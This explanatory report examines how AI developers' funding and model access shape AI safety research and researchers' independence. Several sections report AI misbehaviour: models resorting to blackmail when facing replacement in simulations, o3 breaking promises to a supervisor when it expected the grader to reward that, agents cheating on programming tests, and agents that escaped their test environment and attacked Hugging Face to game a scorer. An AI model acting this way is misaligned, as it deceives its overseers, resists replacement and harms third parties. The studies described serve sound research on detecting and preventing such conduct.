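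Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair pay, and takes larger, well-established industries as its model. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 from a variety of funders, including the AI Safety Fund. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) presents this mixture as a way to stay independent while collaborating with the leading laboratories. UK AISI, the government institute behind the Alignment Project, says that its pooled money will remove barriers to alignment research by paying for people, time and computing.

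All of these organisations have taken money from developers or from funds that developers support, so they have an interest in defending such funding. They are also well placed to know which of their work depended on it.

### How to recognise safety capacity

A list of good papers cannot settle the question, because the tobacco council had one too. Four tests are more informative:

- Validity: does the research measure what matters, or only something easier to measure?
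- Use by others: can people outside the sponsoring company check the work and build on it?
- Effect: did anyone change a model, a release or a working practice because of it?
- Additionality: would the work have happened anyway, as soon and as openly, without the developer's help?

It also matters whether the sponsor would have preferred a different result. A sponsor that lets researchers publish unwelcome findings is evidently paying for more than reassurance, though those findings can still be wrong.

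### A test of virology knowledge

The AI Safety Fund helped pay for SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. The test checks whether a model can give the practical advice that someone with a failing experiment would otherwise seek from an experienced virologist. It has 322 questions with original photographs and microscope images, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*.

Even specialists find the questions hard. The developer of the AI model Beam used a 279-question version and left out the 172 questions that need images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records that human experts scored 21.1% on the remaining 107. Leading AI models now do better than the experts, according to SecureBio, which publishes scores for nine companies' models on a dashboard.

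Mueller and Donoughe report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in their risk policies or in the documents accompanying major releases. The virology test also came up throughout a congressional hearing on AI and biology. The test's results are only mildly unwelcome to developers, because a high score puts pressure on a company to add safeguards but also shows that its model outperforms the experts.

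The test is weaker on validity. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined how eight developers assess biological risk. Question-and-answer tests that a computer can mark made up about 40% of Anthropic's assessments, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had quickly reached top scores on the publicly described tests, and Epoch AI is uncertain what this implies about real danger. A model that cannot answer a virologist's questions is unlikely to help a beginner much, so a low score is fairly reassuring. High scores are harder to interpret because a beginner with good advice may still fail in the laboratory. Mueller and Donoughe themselves call the link between test scores and real-world risk an open question.

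The virology test is therefore a surrogate endpoint, like the one in the heart-drug trials. The drug companies dropped a researcher for testing more rigorously, but in June 2025 the AI developers' association announced that it was funding a more rigorous test, a laboratory study, together with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. Novices would attempt a real multi-step procedure, one group with the help of a leading AI model and the other with only the internet. A board of independent biosafety and national security experts would review the results before publication. Such a review is sensible for this subject, but the public has to rely on the board to allow the publication of an embarrassing result.

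SecureBio, which has a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, might well have built the virology test without developers' money. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), its later test of AI agents, leading models outperformed biologists with doctorates on all three tasks. The paper's acknowledgements list two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, along with unnamed collaborators. The access that developers provided was harder to replace than their money. For one assessment, SecureBio examined an unreleased model with its biological content filters switched off, which nobody with an ordinary account could have done.

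### What Anthropic's fellows found

More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025, and they have worked on a much wider range of subjects. In one project that Anthropic describes, fellows placed 16 leading models in simulated companies where they could send emails and read sensitive information. Models from several developers resorted to harmful acts, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict over their goals. The simulation showed that this behaviour is possible, which was the project's purpose, but it cannot establish how often it would happen in a real company.

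Another group of fellows studied what they call subliminal learning. They had a model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers. A second model, trained on those numbers, also came to prefer owls, although the numbers had nothing to do with them. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even after the fellows filtered the numbers. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same base model. Companies that train new models on the output of old ones may not detect harmful tendencies by inspecting the training data. Fellows mostly work with public models, so other researchers can repeat experiments like this one.

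The fellows' most reusable product is probably a set of software tools for tracing some of the internal steps a model takes to reach an answer. Anthropic released the tools publicly, and researchers can use them to alter one of those steps in a supported model and see whether the answer changes as expected.

An early Anthropic fellow developed a way to block whole classes of attacks on a model's safeguards from only a handful of examples. Anthropic adopted the work and calls it a key component of the protections it used when releasing models under ASL-3, one of the stricter levels in its safety policy. No other fellowship project the company describes had such a clear effect on a release. But Anthropic needed protections of this kind to sell its models under its own rules, so it would probably have paid somebody to develop them anyway.

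The programme also adds researchers to the field. More than 35% of fellows from past groups joined Anthropic to work on safety full-time, and the company says it has helped many more do the same elsewhere. Those who join Anthropic, however, are no longer outsiders.

### Models that please their graders

Some research needs more than money and public models. Developers improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developer intended, or to work out what the grader rewards and produce that. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of these it has learned.

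*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to tell whether a model is serving its developer or seeking a high score. The team generated thousands of fictitious documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader wanted one thing and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies should follow the leadership's preferences if the model serves its developer, and the grader's if it seeks a high score. The team used training rather than a prompt because a capable model might have disbelieved the prompt or recognised a test.

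In one experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The researchers compared an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The table gives the share of attempts in which each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward finishing the task | Grader believed to reward honesty | Difference |
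| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so the documents that favoured finishing the task did not cause this behaviour. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, which suggests that its honesty depended largely on the reward it expected.

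The researchers also tried the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and the method correctly identified each model's aim on a set of short programming tasks. Redwood Research then supplied two models that had learned to cheat on programming tests. For one, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without the cheating. For the other, it was only 15, compared with 2, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had absorbed the cheating less deeply.

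These checks make the method credible, but the trend during training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong, responding to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, expected that safety training would have tipped the balance towards OpenAI's leadership. That may be true of the products OpenAI releases, but it weakens the study less, because the study examined the effects of reinforcement learning without safety training to offset them.

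The result must have been unwelcome to OpenAI, since it suggests that one of the company's main ways of improving a model also teaches the model to favor what the grader rewards over what the company wants. This team experimented on its sponsor's own model, whereas the tobacco council's celebrated grantees never experimented with tobacco smoke. OpenAI also published a summary on its website, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, in which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recommend checking for the problem during training and say that OpenAI's collaboration with Apollo continues.

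Whether the study has changed OpenAI's practice is less clear. The system card for Astra, published six weeks later, reports how often the model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or monitored. That is a related measure, but Højmark and colleagues consider written reasoning an incomplete guide, because a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down.

OpenAI may have paid for Apollo's share of the work. Apollo generally asks its clients to pay a market price, and it refuses payment that depends on the outcome. But OpenAI's more valuable contribution was the saved mid-training versions of o3, which it does not sell.

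### Inside the Hugging Face incident

Access mattered even more in an investigation that OpenAI did not pay for. In July 2026 the company was testing how well its agents could hack software when some of them broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders examine what the agents had done. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third from Redwood Research.

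*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that METR, following its usual policy, took no payment from OpenAI. METR did accept free credits, and the investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth, 400 times the largest award in OpenAI's ordinary credit programme for researchers.

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they questioned the data and reported gaps in it, the company invited them back twice, for six days in all, and gave them a fuller set. In total they had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. From these they established that roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack.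 Many of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for another way to get a passing score. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The agents' motive affects how a company can prevent similar incidents. If the agents had only been trying to get the answers, OpenAI could have concentrated on guarding those answers better. A company whose agents try to outwit the scorer also has reason to remove impossible tasks and to watch what its models do when they cannot succeed. Nobody could have identified the motive from the damage at Hugging Face alone.

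Readers have disputed how independent the report was, because OpenAI set its scope and could redact non-public information. The comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* at LessWrong also raise problems of method, most of which the investigators had disclosed themselves. The investigators could not question the model mainly responsible for the attack. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on other OpenAI models to analyse it, including one that had a minor part in the incident. In at least one case, the analysing model failed to make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the judgements about what the agents were thinking.

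OpenAI acknowledges in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment informed its own analysis. It has since tightened its controls on training and testing, and used the incident to build a new test of whether a model given a very difficult or impossible task will attack targets without permission. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that Astra never did. This looks like a real improvement, although OpenAI has cautioned that a model with no failures in its alignment tests isn't necessarily reliable in other settings. METR doesn't deserve all the credit, because OpenAI also ran its own investigation and brought in advisers such as the security firm CrowdStrike.

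### How typical are these results?

Successful projects show that developer support can produce good research, but not how often it does. Anthropic chose which fellows' projects to describe, and companies rarely publicise fellowships that produced no useful results.

The overall rate that Anthropic publishes has fallen from over 80% of fellows who had produced papers to over 65% who have published work. The drop may mean little, since the newest fellows have had less time to publish. For example, if 130 of 200 fellows have published and 40 of the others started too recently to have done so, the rate among the remaining 160 would be 81%, about the same as before. Neither figure measures how many of the papers other people have used.

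The AI Safety Fund gives outsiders a fairer sample, because the Frontier Model Forum named all eleven recipients in the fund's second round and listed their project titles. Anyone can follow all eleven and count the failures as well as the successes. Morgan State University, for example, is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools, and the University of Toronto is studying the role of sanctions in regulating groups of AI agents. Some of the fund's work will still be hard to judge. Nemesys Insights used an earlier grant to develop about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial threats, but in June 2025 the prompts were still unreleased, pending a review of whether the information was too dangerous to publish.

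### Would it have happened anyway?

Defenders of developer funding say that outsiders need the companies' help and that anyone can check and reuse the results. Each claim is true of some of this work, but the two are seldom true of the same work.

| Work | What developers mainly provided | Could others have provided it? | Can outsiders check the result? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology test | Part of the money | Yes | Yes, if they work on AI and biosafety |
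| Subliminal learning | Stipends, computing and mentors | Probably | Yes |
| Study of o3 and its grader | Saved versions of o3 | No | Only the method, on open-weight models |
| Hugging Face investigation | Transcripts and credits | Not the transcripts | Not without the transcripts |

Developers' money is useful, but money from philanthropists would work as well. Developers' access to their own models is much harder to replace, and the research that depends on it is also the hardest for other scientists to verify. The strongest argument for involving developers is therefore a better argument for giving more researchers this access than for larger grants.

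Critics can also object that companies would have paid for some of this research anyway because it improves their products. That is probably true of the defence that Anthropic built into its safeguards. The objection is a reason not to count everything labelled "safety" as a contribution to the public good. *Safetywashing* (2024) raises a similar doubt about whether AI safety benchmarks measure progress in safety at all.

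But a company that would have paid for the research anyway might not have published it. The company gets a safer product whether its own staff or outsiders do the work, but everyone else benefits only if they can read the results. If OpenAI had studied o3's training without outside researchers, the public might never have learned that the late version broke its promise 87% of the time.

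## Has developer money shaped which AI safety questions get studied?

The study of o3 and the Hugging Face investigation were good research, but they do not show whether developers have drawn researchers away from other questions. Varma (2026), in *Corporate Influence as the Modern 'Thought Police' of AI Research*, argues that they have, through incentives rather than orders. Nobody has to punish scientists for asking awkward questions if salaries, promotions and prestigious publications go to those who ask convenient ones. Varma's evidence is mostly about where money goes, such as the nearly $34 billion that went to companies building large language models in 2024. That figure reflects what investors wanted to own and is a poor guide to what safety researchers chose to study.

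The choice of questions also affects regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) objects that much of the research on AI comes from the companies that new rules would affect. If nobody studies a harm, politicians who wait for evidence will find none and may conclude that the harm is small.

### What companies and universities publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of safety topics. It covers 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, selected from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. Each of the 1,178 had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

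They found the safety papers in two steps. A search for words such as "safety", "bias" and "alignment" in titles and abstracts removed about half of the papers, and a language model then rejected about two-thirds of the rest. A model also sorted the remaining papers into eight categories:

- testing and evaluation
- alignment
- interpretability and transparency
- ethics and bias
- privacy and security
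- AI agents
- policy and governance
- risks after deployment, including addictive or manipulative products

The model sorted each paper into a single category using only its title and abstract. Some papers on flattery and persuasion by chatbots were placed under alignment, for instance, although they also concern deployed products. The study is inconsistent about which OpenAI model did the sorting, so other researchers would struggle to repeat this step.

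Strauss and colleagues also divided the credit for each paper among its authors' employers. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half a paper. By this count, safety made up a larger share of the companies' generative AI papers (about one in six) than of the universities' (about one in eight). The companies concentrated their safety research on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and published more of both after 2022. The universities did much more of the influential work on ethics and bias, such as whether a model treats patients or job applicants differently because of their race.

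The paper gives no single percentage for pre-release research, which would be hard to calculate because testing and evaluation includes work on both unreleased and deployed models. When Strauss and colleagues used two AI models to classify the testing papers, only 15–35% seemed to deal substantially with what happens after release, though the models could not classify many of them. The proportions were roughly the same for companies and universities.

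For harms in deployment, a separate keyword search on eight high-risk subjects found 67 company papers and 217 university papers. That is 4% of all the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities', including papers unrelated to safety. The table shows the counts for each subject as rates.

| Subject | University papers | Per 1,000 | Company papers | Per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
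| Medicine | 53 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 15 | 8 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The gap between 4% and 6% comes almost entirely from medicine and misinformation. Without those two subjects, the rates would be about 3.5% for companies and 3.2% for universities. Several of the universities have medical schools, which probably explains much of the difference in medicine. The companies published twice as often on accuracy as the universities did, as one would expect, since their customers complain when a chatbot invents facts.

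Companies and universities wrote equally rarely about persuasion and addiction, the subjects most relevant to the lawsuits against OpenAI. Strauss and colleagues found no papers from either group on addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them, which was a serious gap.

### What a comparison of employers can show

Strauss and colleagues compared where authors worked, not who paid for their research. A Stanford professor with a grant from OpenAI counts as a university author, so the comparison cannot detect any effect of the grant. A difference between companies and universities also doesn't show that anyone changed subject. If ten alignment researchers leave Berkeley for Anthropic and continue the same work, Anthropic's share of alignment papers will rise and Berkeley's will fall.

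A small difference does not rule out influence either. If grants had persuaded academics everywhere to take up the companies' preferred topics, universities would publish much the same mix of research as companies. The matching rates on persuasion and addiction could therefore mean that developers had no effect on universities or a very large one.

Most grant programmes for AI safety are too recent to explain the pattern in papers that appeared by March 2025. Even the AI Safety Fund and OpenAI's superalignment grants began only in late 2023, and the pattern was largely in place before researchers had spent the money. But technology companies had supported academics in other ways for years, so the dates do not rule out their influence.

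The companies may have had more influence through the papers their own staff wrote. Their generative AI papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. A doctoral student looking for a topic will probably start from widely cited papers, and many of those come from companies. The companies could shape the research agenda this way without giving grants, though other scientists may cite their papers simply because they are good.

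Strauss and colleagues left out system cards and could not include research that companies kept to themselves, so companies may have studied deployment more than their papers suggest. The researchers also have a position, since their project campaigns for AI companies to disclose more, but they are open about this and their method is clear enough for critics to check most of it. The data end before OpenAI's calls for research on mental health and teenage development, so they are a poor guide to what researchers are studying now.

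### Studies that follow the money

Earlier critics mostly worried about who controlled the resources needed for research. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson argued in *Science* in 2023 that companies had come to dominate the computing power, data and talent that AI research requires. In 2022, Young, Katell and Krafft warned about corporate capture of a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Both concerns would apply even if companies attached no conditions to their grants.

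*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) came closer to measuring the effect of funding because it used the acknowledgements in which authors name their funders. Its sample contains 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of the papers. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none.

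The differences in subject matter were much smaller. Gnewuch and Ruas found that the ten most cited academic fields received 77% of the citations in company-funded papers, 75% in papers with other funding and 72% in unfunded papers. Company-funded papers cited more linguistics, while papers with other funding cited more theory. Gnewuch and Ruas describe company-funded research as increasingly insular because it cites other company-funded research more than average. However, their figures show that publicly funded papers and unfunded papers had an even stronger tendency to cite papers from their own group.

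Company funding was therefore associated with a slightly narrower range of cited sources, at least until 2022. The study did not measure which safety topics the papers covered, and citations may not reveal this, since a paper on chatbot addiction could cite the same computer science as one on interpretability. The study also missed any support that authors did not acknowledge.

Research on social media shows clearer signs of a skew. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They found that 49% had at least one author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft through funding, collaboration or employment. If ties were unrelated to topic, about half the papers on every subject should have had them.

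Three of the five subjects fitted that expectation: mental health, political behaviour and the analysis of social networks. Company ties were unusually common in research on the spread of misinformation, much of which consisted of experiments on why people share false headlines, and scarce in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. Studies with company ties tended to examine users' choices, while more independent studies were more likely to examine what the companies had built. This looks like the pattern in the sugar industry, which preferred approaches to tooth decay that did not involve eating less sugar.

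Company ties were also common among editors. Bak-Coleman and colleagues identified 80 academics who had edited papers in the sample, and about a third had ties to the companies. Even an editor who rejects nothing unfairly can affect which questions get studied by finding some subjects more interesting than others.

Still, Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether companies changed researchers' priorities or, like the makers of heart drugs, supported researchers who already shared the companies' priorities. The result for mental health also fits poorly with a simple theory of corporate influence, because some of the most serious accusations against social media companies concern mental health.

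### What the calls ask for

A call for proposals is more direct evidence of what a funder wants. Four recent programmes published the following priorities.

| Programme | Main topics | Nearest it comes to law, policy or limits on use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment Project | Stopping AI systems from taking dangerous actions; designing systems that do not attempt them | Funded economists studying rules and incentives for deployed AI |
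| Multi-agent call | Test environments, group behaviour, protocols between agents, monitoring and control | Excludes research focused on advocating specific legislation |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Evaluation, ethics, robustness, privacy, oversight of agents, severe misuse | Ethics; applicants from social science are welcome |
| Anthropic Fellows | Oversight, control, interpretability, security, model welfare | A separate track on economics and policy |

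These priorities leave out who should pay when an AI system injures somebody, which products companies should keep off the market, and whether development should slow down. The calls are mostly for research on how to make more capable systems safer, on the assumption that companies will build and release them. The title of the multi-agent call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, assumes that such a world will arrive. A researcher could reasonably first ask whether some kinds of agent should be allowed to interact at all.

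The funders leave some room for other ideas. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* invites any project that addresses its two challenges, even one that fits none of the listed problems. But both challenges concern systems that might act against human intentions. Research on a chatbot that does what its maker wants and keeps a lonely teenager talking all night would fall outside them.

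Selection criteria can also favour certain kinds of work. OpenAI says it is especially interested in research that is "empirically grounded, technically strong", which would suit a test of a new safeguard better than a study of liability law. The Alignment Project asks applicants to consider how their research fits "industry or regulatory needs", according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. This wording does not exclude critical work, since a study that supported a ban could meet a regulator's needs. The project also offers venture capital for commercial alignment products, which is no use to someone studying how to restrict such products.

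Anthropic has the most direct influence over topics because its mentors pitch project ideas to the fellows, who choose one and develop it with the mentor. The choice of questions therefore starts with the company's employees, though many doctoral students find their first project the same way, and a newcomer probably learns more from this than from working alone. The subjects are fairly broad. They include "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the problem, and model welfare, the question of whether AI systems might have interests that deserve protection.

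A fund for alignment research need not pay for legal scholarship, so an omission is not necessarily an attempt to avoid a subject. Omissions would do more harm if nobody else covered the missing subjects. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has run a call for research on AI governance, with a deadline in January 2026, and the grants directory Granted AI reports that the funder expects to run more. At least some of the questions that developers leave out therefore have a possible sponsor.

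### Other explanations

Researchers may choose technical safety topics because they find them important. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes two groups with different origins. AI safety grew out of philosophical arguments that highly capable machines could escape human control, and it attracted many people from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. AI ethics grew out of social science and the study of discrimination, and it concentrates on harm that AI systems already cause.

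Roytburg and Miller found 6,442 papers on the two subjects at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations stayed within one side. Even without developer money, this division could easily produce different topics at companies and universities if companies mostly hired from the safety side. Strauss and colleagues think that beliefs about existential risk, as well as commercial incentives, shaped the companies' research.

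The study's sample also included 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics. The numbers would probably not be so close if companies had pushed ethics out of the field. Two of the conferences sampled were devoted largely to ethics, which raises the ethics total, but ethics research had clearly not disappeared.

However, the intellectual tradition has some ties to the companies. Roytburg and Miller credit a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning the philosophers' worries into a technical research programme. Several of its authors worked at Google or OpenAI. People can sincerely hold a view they formed while working for a company, and then teach it to students who never take the company's money.

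Some questions are also easier to study than others. A researcher can test in an afternoon whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but may need years to find out whether using it makes people more isolated. This is probably part of why both companies and universities neglect long-term harm. Funders can make this neglect worse by offering short awards. Anthropic's fellowships last four months and OpenAI's about five, so even a fellow free to choose any topic has reason to choose one with a quick answer.

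Lack of data is a better explanation for universities than for companies. Strauss and colleagues note that developers have records of users' conversations, safety incident reports and internal test results, while outside researchers have little of this. A university team that wanted to study addiction to chatbots would have had trouble finding out how people used them, as critics of OpenAI's mental health grants complained. The companies had the records but published just as little, perhaps because they worried about privacy or about giving evidence to people who were suing them. Either way, a company that decides who can see the data has some control over which questions outsiders can answer, whether or not it funds them.

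*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the skew in corporate safety research to the profit motive, and argues that universities should study the neglected questions but cannot afford to. It compares the $1.5 billion that the US government allocated to non-defence academic research on AI with a similar sum that Google spent on DeepMind alone. The funding gap is a good explanation for why universities build fewer large models, but a less convincing one for why they would neglect liability law or interviews with chatbot users, which need far less computing.

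Finally, funders that do not sell AI often want the same research as AI developers. In June 2026 the US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced a university programme called AI Forge. Griffin (2026) reports in *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* that it will cover interpretability, control and resistance to attack, with $750,000 to $3 million for each project. All three subjects also appear in Anthropic's fellowship programme. The government's interest is national security, and it would presumably have wanted to control its own AI systems even if Anthropic had funded no fellows.

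This is the best evidence that technical priorities need not come from company money. But the UK AI Security Institute, a public funder, suggests that applicants to the Alignment Project look for ideas in lists of research problems by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The advice is sensible because those organisations know the subject well, but it also gives the two developers among them some influence over how researchers spend public money.

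These explanations account for most of what Strauss and colleagues found, even if grants had no effect. The companies more plausibly influenced research through jobs, data and widely cited papers, because these were present throughout the period and reached more people than grants did. Developer grants may matter more as the programmes grow.

### Steering towards neglected problems

Defenders of developer funding can also argue that changing what researchers study is its purpose, since a funder that paid only for what people were already doing would achieve nothing. The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, a smaller grant programme, explicitly requires that the research it funds would not happen without the money, and people would not normally call that capture.

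The multi-agent call is a good example. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* says that market forces will solve some of the problems, and that the call is meant for others that will "fall through the gaps". Strauss and colleagues' data support this, as they found very little safety research on AI agents even though companies were already rushing to sell them. Google DeepMind and its partners have therefore chosen a subject that even the companies' critics found neglected.

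The same argument is weaker for other subjects. Alignment and testing were already the companies' largest areas of safety research, so grants for more work on either need a better justification than general neglect. Specific problems within a popular area can still lack attention, and alignment may need far more work than it gets. But addiction to chatbots was at least as neglected as the safety of agents, and research on it could cost developers more. OpenAI did not offer its mental health grants until the end of 2025, after families had sued.

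The evidence is mixed on whether AI developers choose safety questions only because they are neglected or also to protect their business. A funder that responds only to neglect should sometimes pay for research that could reduce its sales, while one that also protects its business will tend to choose neglected problems whose answers help it sell safer products. OpenAI's 2026 call for research on teenage development explicitly welcomed unfavourable findings, but the main technical calls don't include research on liability or limits on deployment.

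### How to find out

One could measure how grants affect researchers' choice of topics by comparing applicants who won them with those who narrowly missed. The two groups should be similar in ability and interests, since they wanted the same money and reviewers rated them almost equally. Comparing the papers each applicant wrote before and after applying would show who changed topics.

Suppose that 30% of the winners' papers were about alignment before the award and 60% afterwards, while the near misses went from 30% to 50% over the same period. Then 20 points of the winners' increase would probably have happened without the grants, and the grants would account for only the other 10.

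The Alignment Project could provide the first data, because it turned down 41 of its 101 finalists. Comparing those 41 with the 60 winners would reveal a large effect but not a moderate one. If researchers just counted how many teams changed subject, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 28 percentage points, for example 64% of winners and 36% of rejected finalists. To detect smaller differences as reliably, they would have to pool records from several rounds or programmes.

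The comparison has other difficulties. The institute helped all the finalists with their proposals, so it pushed even the unsuccessful ones towards its priorities. Some of those may have found money elsewhere for the same project. And because OpenAI supplied only about a fifth of the total, the comparison would show the effect of the whole coalition's money. Isolating the effect of developer money would require the same comparison for a programme funded by a company alone and for a similar one funded by philanthropy. If both moved researchers equally far towards the same subjects, the source of the money would not matter much for the choice of topic.

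Companies would have to confidentially give independent researchers the names and scores of rejected applicants. They could make the test stronger by awarding grants by lottery among proposals that reviewers rated equally good. The people classifying the papers should not know who received a grant.

They should also record what the winners stopped doing. If an economist drops consumer protection to work on AI alignment, the new project leaves a gap instead of simply adding to the field's research. Even then, the comparison would miss researchers who never applied because their question was not on the list. To include them, somebody would have to ask a broad group of researchers about their plans before a call opened, then check a few years later what they had studied.

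## Does dependence stop researchers from criticising their funders?

Researchers who keep their own topic can still go easy on the company that funds it. A team that finds a flaw in a sponsor's model might describe it in milder words, or decline to comment when a journalist asks whether the company should have released the model. The company doesn't have to threaten them if they already rely on it for something they would hate to lose.

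### What a critic could lose

Mohamed Abdalla, then a doctoral student in machine learning at the University of Toronto, told the New Statesman in 2021 that many academics worried about industry funding but that "whoever acts first is most likely to get harmed". If a laboratory is the only one in its department to turn down a company's grants, it can afford fewer students than the others and will probably publish less, but none would fall behind the others if they all refused. Grants that come up for renewal every year make this worse, because the researcher has to stay on good terms with the company.

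Free computing credits tie researchers to the company that grants them, since they can't be used anywhere else. A team that has built a year of experiments around one company's models cannot easily move those experiments to a competitor's. If the company suspended a critic's account, outsiders would struggle to tell whether an automated monitor had mistaken a safety test for misuse or someone at the company had objected to the criticism.

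Researchers who need a model's internals or training history have to ask its developer. The developer can favour friendly researchers by answering them faster, without punishing the others.

More than a third of Anthropic's past fellows took safety jobs at the company, so a fellow choosing how to word a paper may be thinking about working there. Employees also receive shares, which would lose value if the company had to stop building more capable models. Anthropic appears to take this problem seriously. According to Fortune (2026), it asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero.

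All these pressures are plausible, but it takes other evidence to show that they have kept anyone quiet.

### The Grey Hoodie Project

Abdalla and his brother Moustafa, of Harvard Medical School, made the best-known comparison between technology and tobacco companies as funders of science. They released a first version in October 2020. One conference rejected it as "conspiratorial", and another published it the following year.

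Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, listed the 267 tenure-track research faculty in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They searched the professors' websites and CVs for grants or awards from any of 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. They also identified 49 professors who had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI since 2015. The last column of the table shows what the share with company money would be if none, or all, of the unknown cases had it.

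| Faculty | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| Published on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |

Google had funded 44 of the 77 researchers. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs, internships and support for graduate study, the number with financial ties rose to 125 of 148 known cases, and to 32 of 33 among those who had written on ethics.

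The 118 unknowns are a serious problem, because professors who list their funding may differ from those who don't. The figures also cover whole careers, so a professor who won one small Google award years ago counts the same as one who could not run a laboratory without Google's funding. The study therefore measures contact with companies better than dependence on them.

The ethics figure is the same as the figure for AI faculty in general, which makes it less striking. Companies may have funded AI researchers in general, some of whom also wrote about ethics. Abdalla and Abdalla included the wider group because they saw that the companies' growing interest in AI might explain the pattern.

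They did not check whether funded professors reached more favourable conclusions about the companies. They argue that academics who need grants will feel pressure to make their work more acceptable to funders, but they infer this from the funding. Their data could not have settled the question, because a comparison of 19 funded and 14 unfunded professors would reliably detect only a difference of about 50 percentage points or more.

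Abdalla and Abdalla call the tobacco analogy imperfect and note that people generally think technology companies have done more good than harm. They admit that they used the analogy partly to provoke a gut reaction. Readers of early drafts had insisted that peer review was enough protection, and mentioning tobacco made them reconsider. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that technology companies intend to influence academia. Lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies' intentions, but no comparable collection of documents exists for technology companies.

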